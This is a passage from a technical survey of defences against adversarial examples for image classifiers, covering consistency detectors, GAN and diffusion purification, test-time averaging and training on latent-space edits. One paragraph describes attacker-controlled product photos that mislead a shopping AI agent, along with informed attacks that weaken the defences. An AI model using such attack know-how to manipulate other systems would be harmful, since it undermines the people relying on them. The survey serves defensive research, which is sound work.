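AEGIS, by Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, makes ten copies with ordinary operations such as flips, blur, small distortions and JPEG compression. It computes a *flip score*, the share of copies whose label differs from the input's, which is one minus the consistency. It also computes

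$$\text{Inconsistency}(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{V}\max_c \sum_{i=1}^{V} \mathbf{1}\big[C(x_i) = c\big],$$

the share of copies that disagree with the most common label among them. If an attack turns person 0 into person 2 and every copy goes back to person 0, the flip score is 100% but the inconsistency is 0. If the copies scatter over ten people, both are high. VASA-Defense's consistency does not distinguish these two cases.

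AEGIS combines these scores with three other measures and a discriminator trained to recognise types of attack. Boughdiri and colleagues report results as AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. On small ImageNet pictures in 200 classes, AEGIS scored 0.96 for FGSM, 0.94 for PGD and 0.88 for attacks that move or distort the picture. The ImageNet pictures are varied, and StyleGAN2 struggles to reproduce images of that kind.

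Kalita and Singh used six slight changes: a two-degree rotation, brighter colours, more contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their score averages the share of unchanged labels with a measure of how steady the classifier's confidence is. On 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers, it separated clean images from PGD attacks with an AUROC of 0.83 at a budget of 2/255, 0.80 at 4/255 and 0.73 at 8/255. Stronger attacks were harder to detect, as the inequality about score gaps would suggest. This is a reason to be cautious about VASA-Defense's high detection rates, which are for attacks that make the smallest possible change.

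They also tested informed attacks on four of the classifiers. At 4/255, ordinary PGD changed the label of 98% of images, and the detector had an AUROC of 0.81. The most evasive attack reduced the AUROC to 0.09, far worse than guessing, but this matters little because only 6% of its images fooled the classifier. A less extreme version is more worrying, because it fooled the classifier on 70% of images and lowered the AUROC to 0.67.

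Some systems already produce outputs that a detector can compare. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) uses two networks from automated driving, one that draws boxes around objects and one that traces their outlines. Its consistency score measures how many objects match in both position and label in the two networks' outputs. For one pair of networks, the score averaged 0.91 on clean road scenes and 0.1 or less when an attack targeted either network. The best pairs reached an AUROC of 0.999. When the attack was also designed to make the two outputs agree, the AUROC was 0.95. The detector ran at 20 frames per second.

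*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) takes one set of features from an image and predicts its class with two measures of similarity. One measure responds to faint changes spread over many features, the other to large changes in a few. The detector reports an attack when the two predictions differ. Li and Shoukry prove that it works under certain conditions. It needs neither copies nor a second task, and its only training is a short adjustment of the feature network on clean images.

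Yun and colleagues look for disagreement inside the classifier. They train small networks on clean images to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from the last layer's features, and treat large, concentrated errors as suspicious. A second score measures how much the prediction changes under a few learned alterations of the image. On CIFAR-10, the combined detector reached an AUROC above 0.99 against FGSM and AutoAttack.

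Informed attacks sharply reduced the detector's performance. Yun and colleagues measure robust accuracy over images the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, and count a failure only if the attacked image both fools the classifier and passes the detector. With an attack budget of 8/255 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, robust accuracy was between 21% and 23%. Allowing 20% false alarms raised it to between 38% and 48%.

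VASA-Defense's detection rate of over 80%, with under 20% false alarms, looks much better than this, but the gap narrows when the budgets are similar. With a budget of 0.01 and 5% false alarms, Yun and colleagues measured detection rates of 75% for their own detector and 88% for BEYOND, which compares altered versions of an image using a separately trained network. The VASA tests used different images and attacks, so the results can't be used to rank the methods, but they provide no evidence that generated copies protect better.

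The best result against informed attackers came from combining the layer-based detector with an adversarially trained classifier. At a perturbation size of 8/255 and a 5% false alarm rate, the combination raised robust accuracy from 21–23% to about 93%. VASA-Defense was designed to leave the classifier unchanged, and Wang and colleagues did not test it with a classifier that was already robust.

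## Restoring the right label by reconstruction and averaging

Rejecting an attacked photograph does not identify what it shows. A defence can try to recover the correct label by making a copy of the photograph with a generator and classifying the copy. Wang and colleagues propose this for the images that VASA-Defense rejects, but the idea predates their work.

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa introduced it in 2018 as Defense-GAN. Their defence searches for the generated image closest to the input and returns the classifier's label for that image:

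$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z)-x\|_2^2, \qquad \hat{y} = C(G(z^*)).$$

The defender doesn't need to retrain the classifier or have examples of attacks. The generator was trained only on clean photographs, so the defender hopes it can reproduce the face but not the perturbation.

A two-pixel picture shows when this works. Suppose the generator can make only pictures whose second pixel is 0, and the clean picture is (0.7, 0). If an attacker changes it to (0.7, 0.1), the closest picture the generator can make is (0.7, 0), so reconstruction removes the attack. If the attacker changes it to (0.8, 0) instead, the generator can match the attacked picture exactly, so the whole change remains.

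With a W code, the generator can vary a full-size portrait near any given face in at most 512 of about 3.1 million independent directions. A random perturbation would on average have about 1/6,000 of its squared length in those directions, or 1/340 with a W+ code. Real perturbations are not random, but an attacker has no reason to favour the directions that survive reconstruction unless they know about the generator.

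### Modelling the attack as well as the image

Defense-GAN fits the generator to the whole attacked picture, perturbation included. Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, give the perturbation a separate place to go:

$$\min_{z,\,c}\; \|x' - G(z) - Dc\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|c\|_{1,2}.$$

Each column of $D$ is a perturbation that the defender made in advance from one of 200 training images per class. The columns are grouped by class and type of attack, and the penalty on $c$ pushes the weights of most groups to zero. The program starts from Defense-GAN's answer, updates $z$ and $c$ in turn, and then classifies only $G(z)$. The group that fits best also indicates the type of attack.

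The next table gives percentages averaged over three types of attack, with $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_1$ budgets. An $L_1$ budget caps the sum of the absolute changes.

| Data set | Right label, no defence | Right label, defended | Right type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.7 | 84.2 | 83.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8 | 66.3 | 49.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (100 images) | 0 | 78 | 56 |

These attacks targeted only the classifier, not the defence. The comparison leaves out plain Defense-GAN, so it does not show how much the extra term contributes. The method also requires the defender to collect examples of attacks in advance, which Defense-GAN does not.

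On CIFAR-10, Thaker and colleagues started each search from a random class, and it still usually ended at an image of the correct class. Other defences, such as the CIFAR-10 method of Chai and colleagues, may therefore be harmed less than expected if an attack makes them choose the wrong starting class.

They also prove that the search reaches the true code and perturbation if, at every step,

$$\|\nabla_z f\|^2 + \|\nabla_c f\|^2 \;\ge\; \mu^2\big(\|z-z^*\|^2 + \|c-c^*\|^2\big),$$

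where $f$ is the squared error and $\mu$ is a positive constant. The slope then stays steep until the search arrives, so it cannot get stuck on the way. With a suitable step size and a large enough $\mu$, the remaining error shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step. The proof assumes that the attacked image equals $G(z^*) + Dc^*$ exactly, which is rarely true of a photograph, and the experiments that check the condition use generators with a single layer.

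### Averaging over the photograph and its copies

A single reconstruction gives the classifier one more chance to be right, and edited copies give it many. Chai and colleagues combine the outputs for the original and for $N$ copies in a weighted average:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{C(x_1)+\cdots+C(x_N)}{N}, \qquad s = \alpha\,\bar{s} + (1-\alpha)\,C(x).$$

Here $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ are the copies, and $\bar{s}$ is the classifier's mean output on them. Setting $\alpha = 0$ uses only the original, and $\alpha = 1$ uses only the copies. They choose $\alpha$ by accuracy on validation images and keep it fixed for the test images.

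Suppose a classifier with two classes gives the true class a probability of 0.1 on an attacked image and 0.8 on average over the copies. With $\alpha = 0.6$ the result is

$$0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.52,$$

so the right label wins narrowly. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it is 0.45, and the false label wins although the copies clearly favour the true one. The turning point is $\alpha = 4/7$, or about 0.57.

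A value of $\alpha$ chosen on clean images is likely to be too low for attacked ones. The classifier is usually more accurate on clean photographs than on their reconstructions, so the original should get a large weight unless it has been attacked, in which case it is the one input known to mislead the classifier. A system with a detector could use a moderate $\alpha$ for the images it accepts and $\alpha = 1$ for those it rejects.

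The formula in the paper averages raw scores, which have no upper or lower limit, rather than probabilities. An attacker who makes the classifier extremely confident can therefore outweigh any number of copies. Suppose the true class trails by 20 points on the attacked image and leads by 2 on every copy. If the copies have a weight of $\alpha = 0.6$, the average lead is $0.4 \times (-20) + 0.6 \times 2 = -6.8$, so the true class still loses. It would win only if $\alpha$ were above 0.91. Averaging probabilities limits the attacker's influence, because the true class's probability on the attacked image can't fall below 0.

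One worked example in the supplement by Chai and colleagues averages probabilities. The classifier gave an unsmiling face a 56.4% chance of smiling. For the reconstruction and 31 copies with new fine styles, its estimates ranged from 1.4% to 91.4%. Of these 32 estimates, 24 were below 50%, and the mean of all 32 was 30.6%, which gives the correct label of "not smiling". Fine styles mainly change colour, which should not affect a smile, so the wide range shows that the classifier was unstable on this face. Averaging helps in such cases because many of the errors are in different directions and partly cancel.

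### Small gains on clean faces

The face experiments cover 40 yes-or-no attributes in CelebA-HQ, with a separate classifier for each. Every decision uses the photograph and 31 copies, for a total of 32 views.

Chai and colleagues first compared types of edit on 12 of the attributes. Every type seemed to help on the validation images, but this was almost bound to happen because they chose $\alpha$ on those same images and could always set $\alpha = 0$, which ignores the copies. On the test images, only style mixing at the fine layers reliably helped.

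Over all 40 attributes, fine mixing raises accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points on average, or about two of the 2,824 test faces. Adding small shifts of colour and position raises the gain to 0.13 points, fewer than four faces. Lipstick, wavy hair and high cheekbones account for over 60% of this net improvement, while 14 attributes get slightly worse. The largest loss is 0.52 points for big lips, where the classifier's accuracy was already only 53.6%, compared with 50% for guessing on a balanced set.

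Cropping achieves about as much as style mixing with a fraction of the computation. Chai and colleagues made the crops by enlarging each face from 1024 to 1056 pixels and cutting out a random 1024-pixel square. Combining crops, colour shifts and generated copies worked better than any of them alone, so the copies add some variation that cropping cannot. The benefits were also small on cars and cats.

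The gains level off at around 16 copies. A simple model of averaging explains why. If each copy's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their mean is

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\Big).$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, this comes to $0.34\,\sigma^2$ for 16 copies, $0.32\,\sigma^2$ for 31 and $0.30\,\sigma^2$ for 1,000. Adding copies reduces only the part of the error that differs between them. If the reconstruction has lost a hat or given the face the wrong mouth, every copy has the same error.

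Two attempts to improve on this made little difference. Discarding the copies of badly reconstructed faces worked no better than choosing $\alpha$ well. A smaller generator with a faster inversion method gave an average gain of 0.10 points, with or without the shifts of colour and position, so the slow search at full resolution seems unnecessary for this purpose.

### Attacks on the classifier alone

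The classifier's accuracy has far more room to improve on attacked images than on clean photographs. Chai and colleagues used FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks to change the classifier's output, then searched for the attacked image's code, as Defense-GAN does. They report no attack designed to account for the reconstruction or the averaging.

All three attacks greatly reduced the accuracy of the classifiers for smiling, arched eyebrows, wavy hair and youth. The plain reconstruction restored much of the lost accuracy in every case, and averaging over copies raised accuracy further in most. For smiling, averaging helped against FGSM and PGD but not Carlini–Wagner. The results appear only in bar charts without percentages, so exact accuracies are unavailable.

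Averaging helped in only 6 of 12 cases of ordinary image damage from JPEG compression, blur or random noise. Random noise prevented the search from finding a good match, and the resulting reconstructions were harder to classify than the noisy photographs. The damage hardly affected the classifiers themselves, possibly because they average each 4 × 4 block of pixels before processing the face. Running the defence on every input would therefore introduce errors on grainy photographs that nobody has attacked.

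In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues tested how much averaging helps against an attacker who expects it. They used ordinary flips and crops, which need no generator. They chose these in advance so that an attacker could compute exact gradients through the whole average, and ran AutoAttack on it.

On seven CIFAR-10 classifiers that already had some resistance to attacks, averaging raised robust accuracy by 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points, or 2.0 on average. On an ImageNet classifier, robust accuracy rose from 4.2% to 6.4%. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The gain was larger for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier under an attack budget of 2/255, from 16.2% to 29.8%. Pérez and colleagues chose this smaller budget because the usual 8/255 reduces such a classifier's accuracy to almost zero.

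Copies from a generator vary more than flips and crops, so they might protect somewhat better. But an informed attacker can look for a perturbation that works on most of the copies at once. Averaging offers little defence against that, so any strong protection has to come from the reconstruction.

### Attacks on the reconstruction

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* tested the reconstruction against an informed attacker. The experiment used CelebA-HQ faces, classifiers for eyeglasses and smiling, and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attacker ran the complete defence forwards, estimated gradients with BPDA and averaged them over random draws.

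Three of the defences in the table invert the image with StyleGAN2 and classify the reconstruction without edits or averaging. The encoder is pSp, by Richardson and colleagues, and the combination of encoder and search uses Chai and colleagues' published code. NVAE is a variational autoencoder, and DiffPure is the paper's proposed diffusion method. All figures are percentages of correct labels.

| Defence | Eyeglasses, clean | Eyeglasses, attacked | Smiling, clean | Smiling, attacked |
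|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | 99.43 | 0.00 | 93.55 | 0.00 |
| Search alone | 97.76 | 10.80 | 93.49 | 3.41 |
| Encoder, then search | 99.37 | 26.37 | 93.68 | 0.78 |
| Encoder alone | 93.95 | 75.00 | 90.55 | 40.40 |
| DiffPure, less noise | 93.87 | 89.47 | 89.78 | 55.73 |
| DiffPure, more noise | 93.77 | 90.63 | 87.62 | 59.12 |

On clean faces in the eyeglasses task, adding the search to the encoder raises accuracy by 5.4 points. Under attack, it lowers accuracy from 75% to 26%. On the smiling task, both methods that search fail almost completely, and even the encoder alone is right less than half the time.

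These results are very different from those in the bar charts, where the same kind of reconstruction recovered much of the lost accuracy. The defence was similar in both cases, but here the attacker knew about it.

### How a closer match can restore the attack

The search sees only the attacked image $x' = x + \delta$, so it tries to match that image instead of the clean one. For the squared error,

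$$\|G(w)-x'\|^2 = \|G(w)-x\|^2 - 2\,\big\langle G(w)-x,\; \delta\big\rangle + \|\delta\|^2.$$

The term $\|\delta\|^2$ does not depend on the code. The term $\|G(w)-x\|^2$ favours images close to the clean face, and the inner product those that differ from it in the direction of $\delta$. Between two codes whose images are equally close to the clean face, the search therefore favours the one that reproduces more of the attack.

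Early in the search, most of the loss comes from large errors in pose and lighting. Once those are corrected, the loss can only fall further by matching fine detail, which includes the perturbation. LPIPS could worsen this problem because it favors generated images that produce the same responses in a vision network as the attacked image, and an attack on one network often disturbs others too.

An encoder on its own makes one estimate without refining it. It discards detail that it never learned to record, which lowers accuracy on clean faces somewhat but also removes some of the attack. NVAE's results fit this explanation, since it copies clean faces well enough for 99.43% accuracy but offers no protection.

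The three StyleGAN2 results are too few and too mixed to prove that a closer match always makes a defence weaker. The experiment did not test the same encoder with and without search, because pSp and the encoder of Chai and colleagues are different networks. The paper also gives no reconstruction distances for these faces, so clean accuracy has to stand in for closeness. By that measure, the combination matches the eyeglasses images better than search alone, but it also resists the attack better. On smiling, the combination resists the attack less well, with 0.78% against 3.41% for search alone.

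A cleaner experiment would start from a single encoder and measure accuracy under attack after 0, 50, 100 and up to 500 steps of search. Chai and colleagues did this for clean smile images but not for attacked ones. Fine mixing replaces the codes where small perturbations are most likely to end up, so it might recover some of the accuracy lost during the search. None of these experiments tested edited copies against an informed attacker.

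### Why an approximate attack can flatter a defence

The encoder's 75% may itself be too high, because BPDA computes its gradients as if the defence returned its input unchanged. This is a fair approximation for a method that copies the image closely, but the estimated gradients can point the attacker in a poor direction when an encoder returns a noticeably different face.

The encoder and the generator are ordinary networks, so an attacker could compute exact gradients through both. On Fashion-MNIST, such an attack left InvGAN with 49% accuracy, compared with 71% under BPDA. Part of the encoder's advantage over search could therefore come from a weaker attack, although the gap of nearly 49 points on the eyeglasses task is probably too large for that alone to explain.

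DiffPure provides a direct measurement of this effect. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* reports several tests of the same defence on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| Test | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.02% |
| AutoAttack on the classifier alone | 89.58% |
| Attack by random search, without gradients | 85.42% |
| BPDA with averaging over random draws | 81.40% |
| AutoAttack through the whole defence | 70.64% |

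The defence looks perfect when attacks target only the classifier. It loses about 8 points against attacks that use approximate gradients, and a further 11 against attacks that use full gradients. The StyleGAN2 methods were not tested against full gradients, so their figures are best read as upper limits.

### The move to diffusion models

GANs have two handicaps as purifiers. They tend to leave out part of the variety in their training images, a failing known as *mode collapse*, and they need an inversion step that can go wrong or copy the attack. A diffusion model avoids the inversion. DiffPure adds noise to the image and then lets the model remove it:

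$$x_\kappa = \sqrt{\kappa}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\kappa}\;\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise with standard deviation 1, and $\kappa$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise gets stronger. These models usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1, so a perturbation of 8/255 becomes 0.063. At $\kappa = 0.9$, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. This masks the perturbation but leaves the subject's outlines visible, and the model fills in the detail from what it has learned about clean images.

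Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much erases the subject. The paper proves that the distributions of clean and attacked images move steadily closer together as the noise increases. It also proves that, with high probability, the purified image $\hat{x}$ satisfies

$$\|\hat{x}-x\| \;\le\; \|\delta\| + A\sqrt{1/\kappa - 1} + \tfrac{1}{2}B\ln(1/\kappa),$$

where $A$ depends on the number of pixel values and $B$ on the size of the model's corrections.

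The evidence for DiffPure comes from its experiments rather than from this bound, which accounts for the harm of adding noise but not the benefit. Its right-hand side is smallest when there is no noise. The bound is also very loose. On CIFAR-10, $A$ is at least 78, so with $\kappa = 0.9$ the noise adds more than 26 to the bound, while the perturbation is only about 3.5 long.

The DiffPure experiments included the kinds of varied images on which GAN inversion had failed. On clean CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure kept accuracy at 89% to 91%, depending on the amount of noise. Chai and colleagues got 84.68% from StyleGAN2 reconstructions, but with a different classifier. On ImageNet, with an attack budget of 4/255, DiffPure raised a standard network's accuracy under AutoAttack to 40.9%, while the best adversarially trained version in the comparison reached 37.9%.

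DiffPure's advantage was greatest against attacks the defender had not prepared for. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained against $L_\infty$ attacks kept 49.0% accuracy under that kind of attack, 19.2% under an $L_2$ attack and 4.8% under one that moves pixels slightly instead of recolouring them. DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% on the same three attacks, because it never trains on attacks and so isn't tuned to one kind.

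The method is too slow for real-time use because removing the noise takes many passes through a large network. According to the paper, diffusion models are also sensitive to colour, so they cannot undo damage to an image's colours.

### Later attacks and the position in 2026

Later tests found DiffPure less robust than its original scores indicated. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026; not the InvGAN team) note in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* that attackers who knew the defence have since lowered the robustness reported for diffusion purification.

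Computing an exact gradient through the many denoising steps would need a great deal of memory, so the original tests in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* obtain the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. This gradient is accurate only if the numerical errors stay small, and the paper checks it against an exact solution only for one-dimensional data.

Randomness also makes these defenses hard to evaluate. A version of DiffPure with almost no randomness in the denoising stage kept only 39.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.6% for the random version. Either the randomness gives real protection or it makes a weakness harder for the attack to find. An attacker can determine which by averaging over more random draws or computing better gradients.

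By 2026 purifiers were also being tested as protection for AI agents. Lin and colleagues placed them in front of an agent that reads a web-shop page and chooses one of five products. The attacker controls the photograph of a wrong product and can change each colour value by up to 64/255. A change that large is visible, but people could still recognise the products. The next table shows how often the agent chose correctly on 60 attacked pages.

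| Defence | Loss on clean pages | Attacker unaware of the defence | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Diffusion with one noise level | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Divide-and-Conquer is a recent diffusion purifier that adds extra noise where the agent's vision network responds most strongly. This targeting had no measurable benefit, and the overall amount of noise accounted for the protection. The informed attack lowered the standard version's score by 30 points. With 60 pages, the 95% interval around its 57.5% score runs from 45% to 70%, and a better attack could lower the true figure further.

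Defenses that use diffusion models instead of GANs still rely on averaging. Each run of a diffusion purifier gives a slightly different copy, and Lin and colleagues combine several copies into one decision, much as Chai and colleagues combined edited faces. On questions about text in photographs, averaging the scores of four copies lowered clean accuracy by 10.8 points, while a majority vote over 20 copies lowered it by 4.0. Shrinking the photographs to the diffusion model's resolution of 256 × 256 lowered it far more, by 35.7 points, because small text became unreadable.

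The version in the table is also faster than the original. It needs four denoising steps instead of 200, which cuts the time for one copy of a web page from 46 seconds to about one on an H100 GPU. Making twenty copies of a photograph with text still takes about 28 seconds, roughly as long as Chai and colleagues needed to invert one face on an older GPU.

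## Training classifiers on edited copies

A defender who trains on edited copies inverts only the training images, before deployment. The finished classifier then labels a new photograph in a single pass, without a generator. Inversion can still take a long time. AdvMix, the method of Gowal and colleagues, uses 2,000 search steps per image. Roich and colleagues ran 450 steps a minute on a consumer GPU. At that speed, inverting 30,000 faces with AdvMix would take about 93 days on one GPU, but the resulting codes can be stored and reused.

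Making the edited copies in advance, from training photographs, also avoids a weakness of the other uses. These photographs are clean, so a close GAN reconstruction cannot copy an attacker's perturbation, and the defender already knows the correct labels.

AdvMix and NaTra prepare a classifier for changes that occur naturally, such as different lighting, skin tone or head angle, whereas ordinary adversarial training prepares it for small pixel changes chosen by an attacker. A classifier that handles new lighting well may still fail against those pixel changes.

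### How AdvMix finds difficult styles

With $z_\parallel$ again for the part of a W+ code that may matter for the label and $z_\perp$ for the rest, AdvMix trains the classifier $C_\theta$ with the objective

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\tilde z_\perp \in \mathcal{Z}_\perp} L\big(C_\theta(G(z_\parallel, \tilde z_\perp)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

This has the same form as adversarial training, but the inner maximum searches over styles instead of pixel changes. For faces, the procedure is:

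1. Search for the code of each training image and store it. The loss compares pixels and VGG-16 features. An extra term, with a fifth of the weight, swaps in random fine styles and compares the features of the mixed image with those of the photograph. This favours codes that still give a similar face after mixing.
2. Keep the first eight vectors of the code and take the other ten from a random code.
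3. Adjust those ten vectors by gradient ascent to raise the classifier's loss. There are seven steps of 0.005, and no number may move more than 0.03 from its random starting value.
4. Repeat from five random codes and keep the copy with the highest loss. The search can stop early if the classifier mislabels a copy.
5. Update the classifier on that copy, using the original label.

Only the first step can be finished before training starts. The difficult styles depend on the current classifier, so the program has to search for them again as the classifier learns. Without early stopping, a search with five starts of seven steps each requires about 40 generated images per training image on every pass through the data.

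The published code differs slightly from the paper. It replaces every vector after the eighth, which changes the two layers at 64 × 64 as well as those at 128 × 128 and above.

To measure how much the search helps, Gowal and colleagues also trained classifiers with *random mixing*, which inserts random fine styles without searching for difficult ones.

### A test with coloured digits

Gowal and colleagues first tried AdvMix on Color-MNIST, where they knew which part of the image was irrelevant. In the training set, they coloured each handwritten digit close to a mean colour for its class, so a classifier could learn to recognise a 3 by its colour. In the test set, they chose colours uniformly at random. They varied the spread of the training colours and trained a new StyleGAN for each setting, using only the training images.

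At every spread, random mixing and AdvMix beat ordinary training, pixel-level adversarial training and mixup, which blends two images and their labels. Pixel-level training also helped here, because its budget of 0.1 allowed slight changes of colour.

The two mixing methods did about equally well when the generator produced all colours equally often. To find a difference between them, Gowal and colleagues trained the generator on skewed datasets. In one experiment, most of the digits were zeros and ones, or just zeros, so the colours of the other digits became rare. In the other, they used only red, green and blue digits, made 99% or 99.9% of them red, and trained a linear classifier. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

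| Experiment | Method | Balanced generator | Skewed | Heavily skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten colours, convolutional network | Random mixing | 99.11 | 98.87 | 97.63 |
| Ten colours, convolutional network | AdvMix | 99.19 | 99.07 | 98.79 |
| Three colours, linear classifier | Random mixing | 88.55 | 83.18 | 53.56 |
| Three colours, linear classifier | AdvMix | 85.07 | 85.02 | 85.00 |

When 99.9% of the digits are red, random mixing rarely gives the classifier a green or blue one to train on, and the classifier's accuracy falls to 53.56%. With AdvMix, it stays at 85%. But when the generator is balanced, AdvMix's search lowers accuracy by 3.5 points, which Gowal and colleagues attribute to the instability of adversarial training.

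It is unclear how AdvMix finds the rare colours so reliably. Five random draws would include green or blue for only about one image in 200, and the 0.03 limit keeps the search close to each draw. Perhaps small changes to this generator's latent code are enough to change a digit's colour.

### Results on faces

For faces, Gowal and colleagues used CelebA and a StyleGAN that others had trained. They reduced the copies to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes most fine texture, so the classifier probably learned mainly from changes in colour and lighting.

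The next table gives each method's percentage accuracy, first on ordinary test photographs and then after a stronger style search with ten random starts. In the search, a photograph counts as an error if the classifier mislabels any variant of it. Gowal and colleagues withheld the names of three attributes because of their sensitive connotations.

| Training | Attribute 1 | Smiling | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
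|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.49 / 40.35 | 90.22 / 18.60 | 83.52 / 3.31 | 78.05 / 0.23 |
| Pixel attacks, 4/255 | 95.34 / 48.91 | 91.11 / 60.93 | 81.43 / 52.92 | 76.61 / 9.74 |
| Pixel attacks, 8/255 | 95.22 / 45.01 | 89.29 / 56.19 | 79.46 / 62.71 | 74.39 / 5.68 |
| Random mixing | 96.70 / 39.41 | 90.36 / 23.51 | 84.49 / 3.19 | 76.41 / 0.42 |
| AdvMix | 97.56 / 84.29 | 92.29 / 74.55 | 85.65 / 69.55 | 79.47 / 47.95 |

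On ordinary photographs, AdvMix gains 1.1 to 2.1 points over ordinary training. For smiling, the gain removes 21% of the errors. Random mixing gains at most one point and loses 1.6 points on attribute 4, so the search matters more here than it did on digits with a balanced generator.

The differences under the style search are much larger, but the comparison favours AdvMix, which was trained against the same kind of search. Surprisingly, pixel-level training raised smile accuracy under the search from 18.60% to 60.93% without using any style changes, while random mixing reached only 23.51%.

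In some of the failures, the correct label may also have changed, if one of the unnamed attributes depends on colour. Nobody can check this without knowing what the attributes are.

The search did expose a plausible flaw in the smile classifier, which was more likely to label faces with brighter skin and rosier cheeks as "smiling". Gowal and colleagues suspect that the classifier had linked smiles with flash photography, since people often smile for such pictures.

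AdvMix was not tested against pixel attacks. Its results are evidence of better accuracy on faces and resistance to one kind of style change.

### How NaTra limits each edit

NaTra, by Wang and colleagues, shifts codes along chosen axes instead of taking fine styles from a random image. It can therefore change head angle or expression, which AdvMix mostly doesn't change. Its encoder also replaces the 2,000-step search with a single pass.

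NaTra uses several codes per image to get better reconstructions. Each code helps rebuild some regions, and NaTra merges the codes' feature maps at an intermediate layer, using learned channel weights. Wang and colleagues call this *latent codes expansion*.

If $w_i$ is the code of image $i$ and $S$ the set of attributes that should not affect the label, the training objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{s \in S,\;\|\hat w_i - w_i\| \le \epsilon_i} L\big(C_\theta(G(\hat w_i)),\, \tilde y_i\big),$$

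where $\hat w_i$ is the code after a shift along the axis for attribute $s$. Each image has its own bound $\epsilon_i$ and its own softened label $\tilde y_i$.

The bound adapts to each image because some images lie closer than others to the classifier's decision boundary. The program tries edits slightly beyond the current bound, at $\epsilon_i + \rho$, and raises the bound only if the classifier still classifies them correctly.

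Suppose a face's bound starts at 0.03, $\rho$ is 0.01 and the classifier first fails at 0.06. The bound rises to 0.04 and then stops at 0.05. NaTra sets the amount of label smoothing to $\alpha = c\,\epsilon_i$, so with $c = 2$ this face gets $\alpha = 0.1$. If the classifier first fails at 0.04 on another face, that face's bound stays at 0.03 and its $\alpha$ is 0.06. NaTra also trains the classifier on the edits it uses to test the bound, so adapting the bound needs no extra images.

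This procedure has the same weakness as NaTra's circular validity test.

### What NaTra's results measure

Wang and colleagues tested NaTra on CelebA-HQ faces and on LSUN cats and cars. The table gives test accuracy in percent. "Random noise" adds random numbers to the latent code. One of the two mixup methods blends pixels, and the other blends latent codes.

| Training | Glasses | Gender | Smiling | Age | Identity | Cats | Cars |
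|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.82 | 90.32 | 84.16 | 79.76 | 75.87 | 92.36 | 90.10 |
| Pixel attacks | 95.86 | 91.41 | 84.28 | 79.81 | 75.69 | 92.50 | 91.05 |
| Mixup of pixels | 95.92 | 90.35 | 84.18 | 79.96 | 76.12 | 92.37 | 89.80 |
| Mixup of codes | 96.91 | 90.41 | 84.28 | 79.81 | 75.69 | 92.33 | 89.83 |
| Random noise | 97.12 | 91.56 | 86.12 | 81.79 | 76.16 | 93.25 | 90.69 |
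| NaTra, one code per image | 97.56 | 92.29 | 85.65 | 79.47 | 76.21 | 93.03 | 91.76 |
| NaTra, fixed bound | 97.83 | 92.35 | 85.72 | 79.55 | 76.41 | 93.62 | 92.14 |
| NaTra | 98.11 | 93.10 | 86.33 | 80.18 | 77.02 | 94.15 | 92.86 |

Compared with ordinary training, NaTra raises accuracy from 75.87% to 77.02% for identity, from 92.36% to 94.15% for cats and from 90.10% to 92.86% for cars. Adapting the bound accounts for 0.5 to 0.7 points of these gains.

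Wang and colleagues write that NaTra improves on adversarial training by about 8% and on mixup by about 4%. Their tables do not support either figure. The largest gain over adversarial training is 2.25 points, for glasses, and the largest over mixup is 3.06 points, for cars.

Random noise comes close to NaTra in several columns and beats it by 1.6 points on age. A defender might therefore get much of the benefit on faces without finding any style axes.

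The table also has signs of copying errors. The four attribute scores for NaTra with one code per image are identical to AdvMix's scores on CelebA. Wang and colleagues list AdvMix among their baselines but give it no row, so the NaTra row may contain AdvMix's published results under the wrong name. The column headings also differ, with smiling second in the AdvMix results and third here. The rows for pixel attacks and mixup of codes also share three scores. These repetitions make the smaller differences hard to trust.

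Wang and colleagues measure accuracy on natural test photographs, although they call the experiment a robustness evaluation. They show a few edited images that NaTra learned to classify correctly, but they don't report accuracy on a whole set of edited images or under pixel attacks.

### Generated images and pixel attacks

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) write that training on views edited in latent space can improve accuracy and reduce reliance on misleading correlations, but does not improve robustness to pixel perturbations of limited size. They offer no new experiment on this point. Their method generates entirely new images and combines them with adversarial training.

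They first train a generator and an ordinary classifier $C_0$ on the same training set. The generator produces a million images $\hat x$, and $C_0$ labels them. A new classifier then trains on attacked versions of both the real and the generated images:

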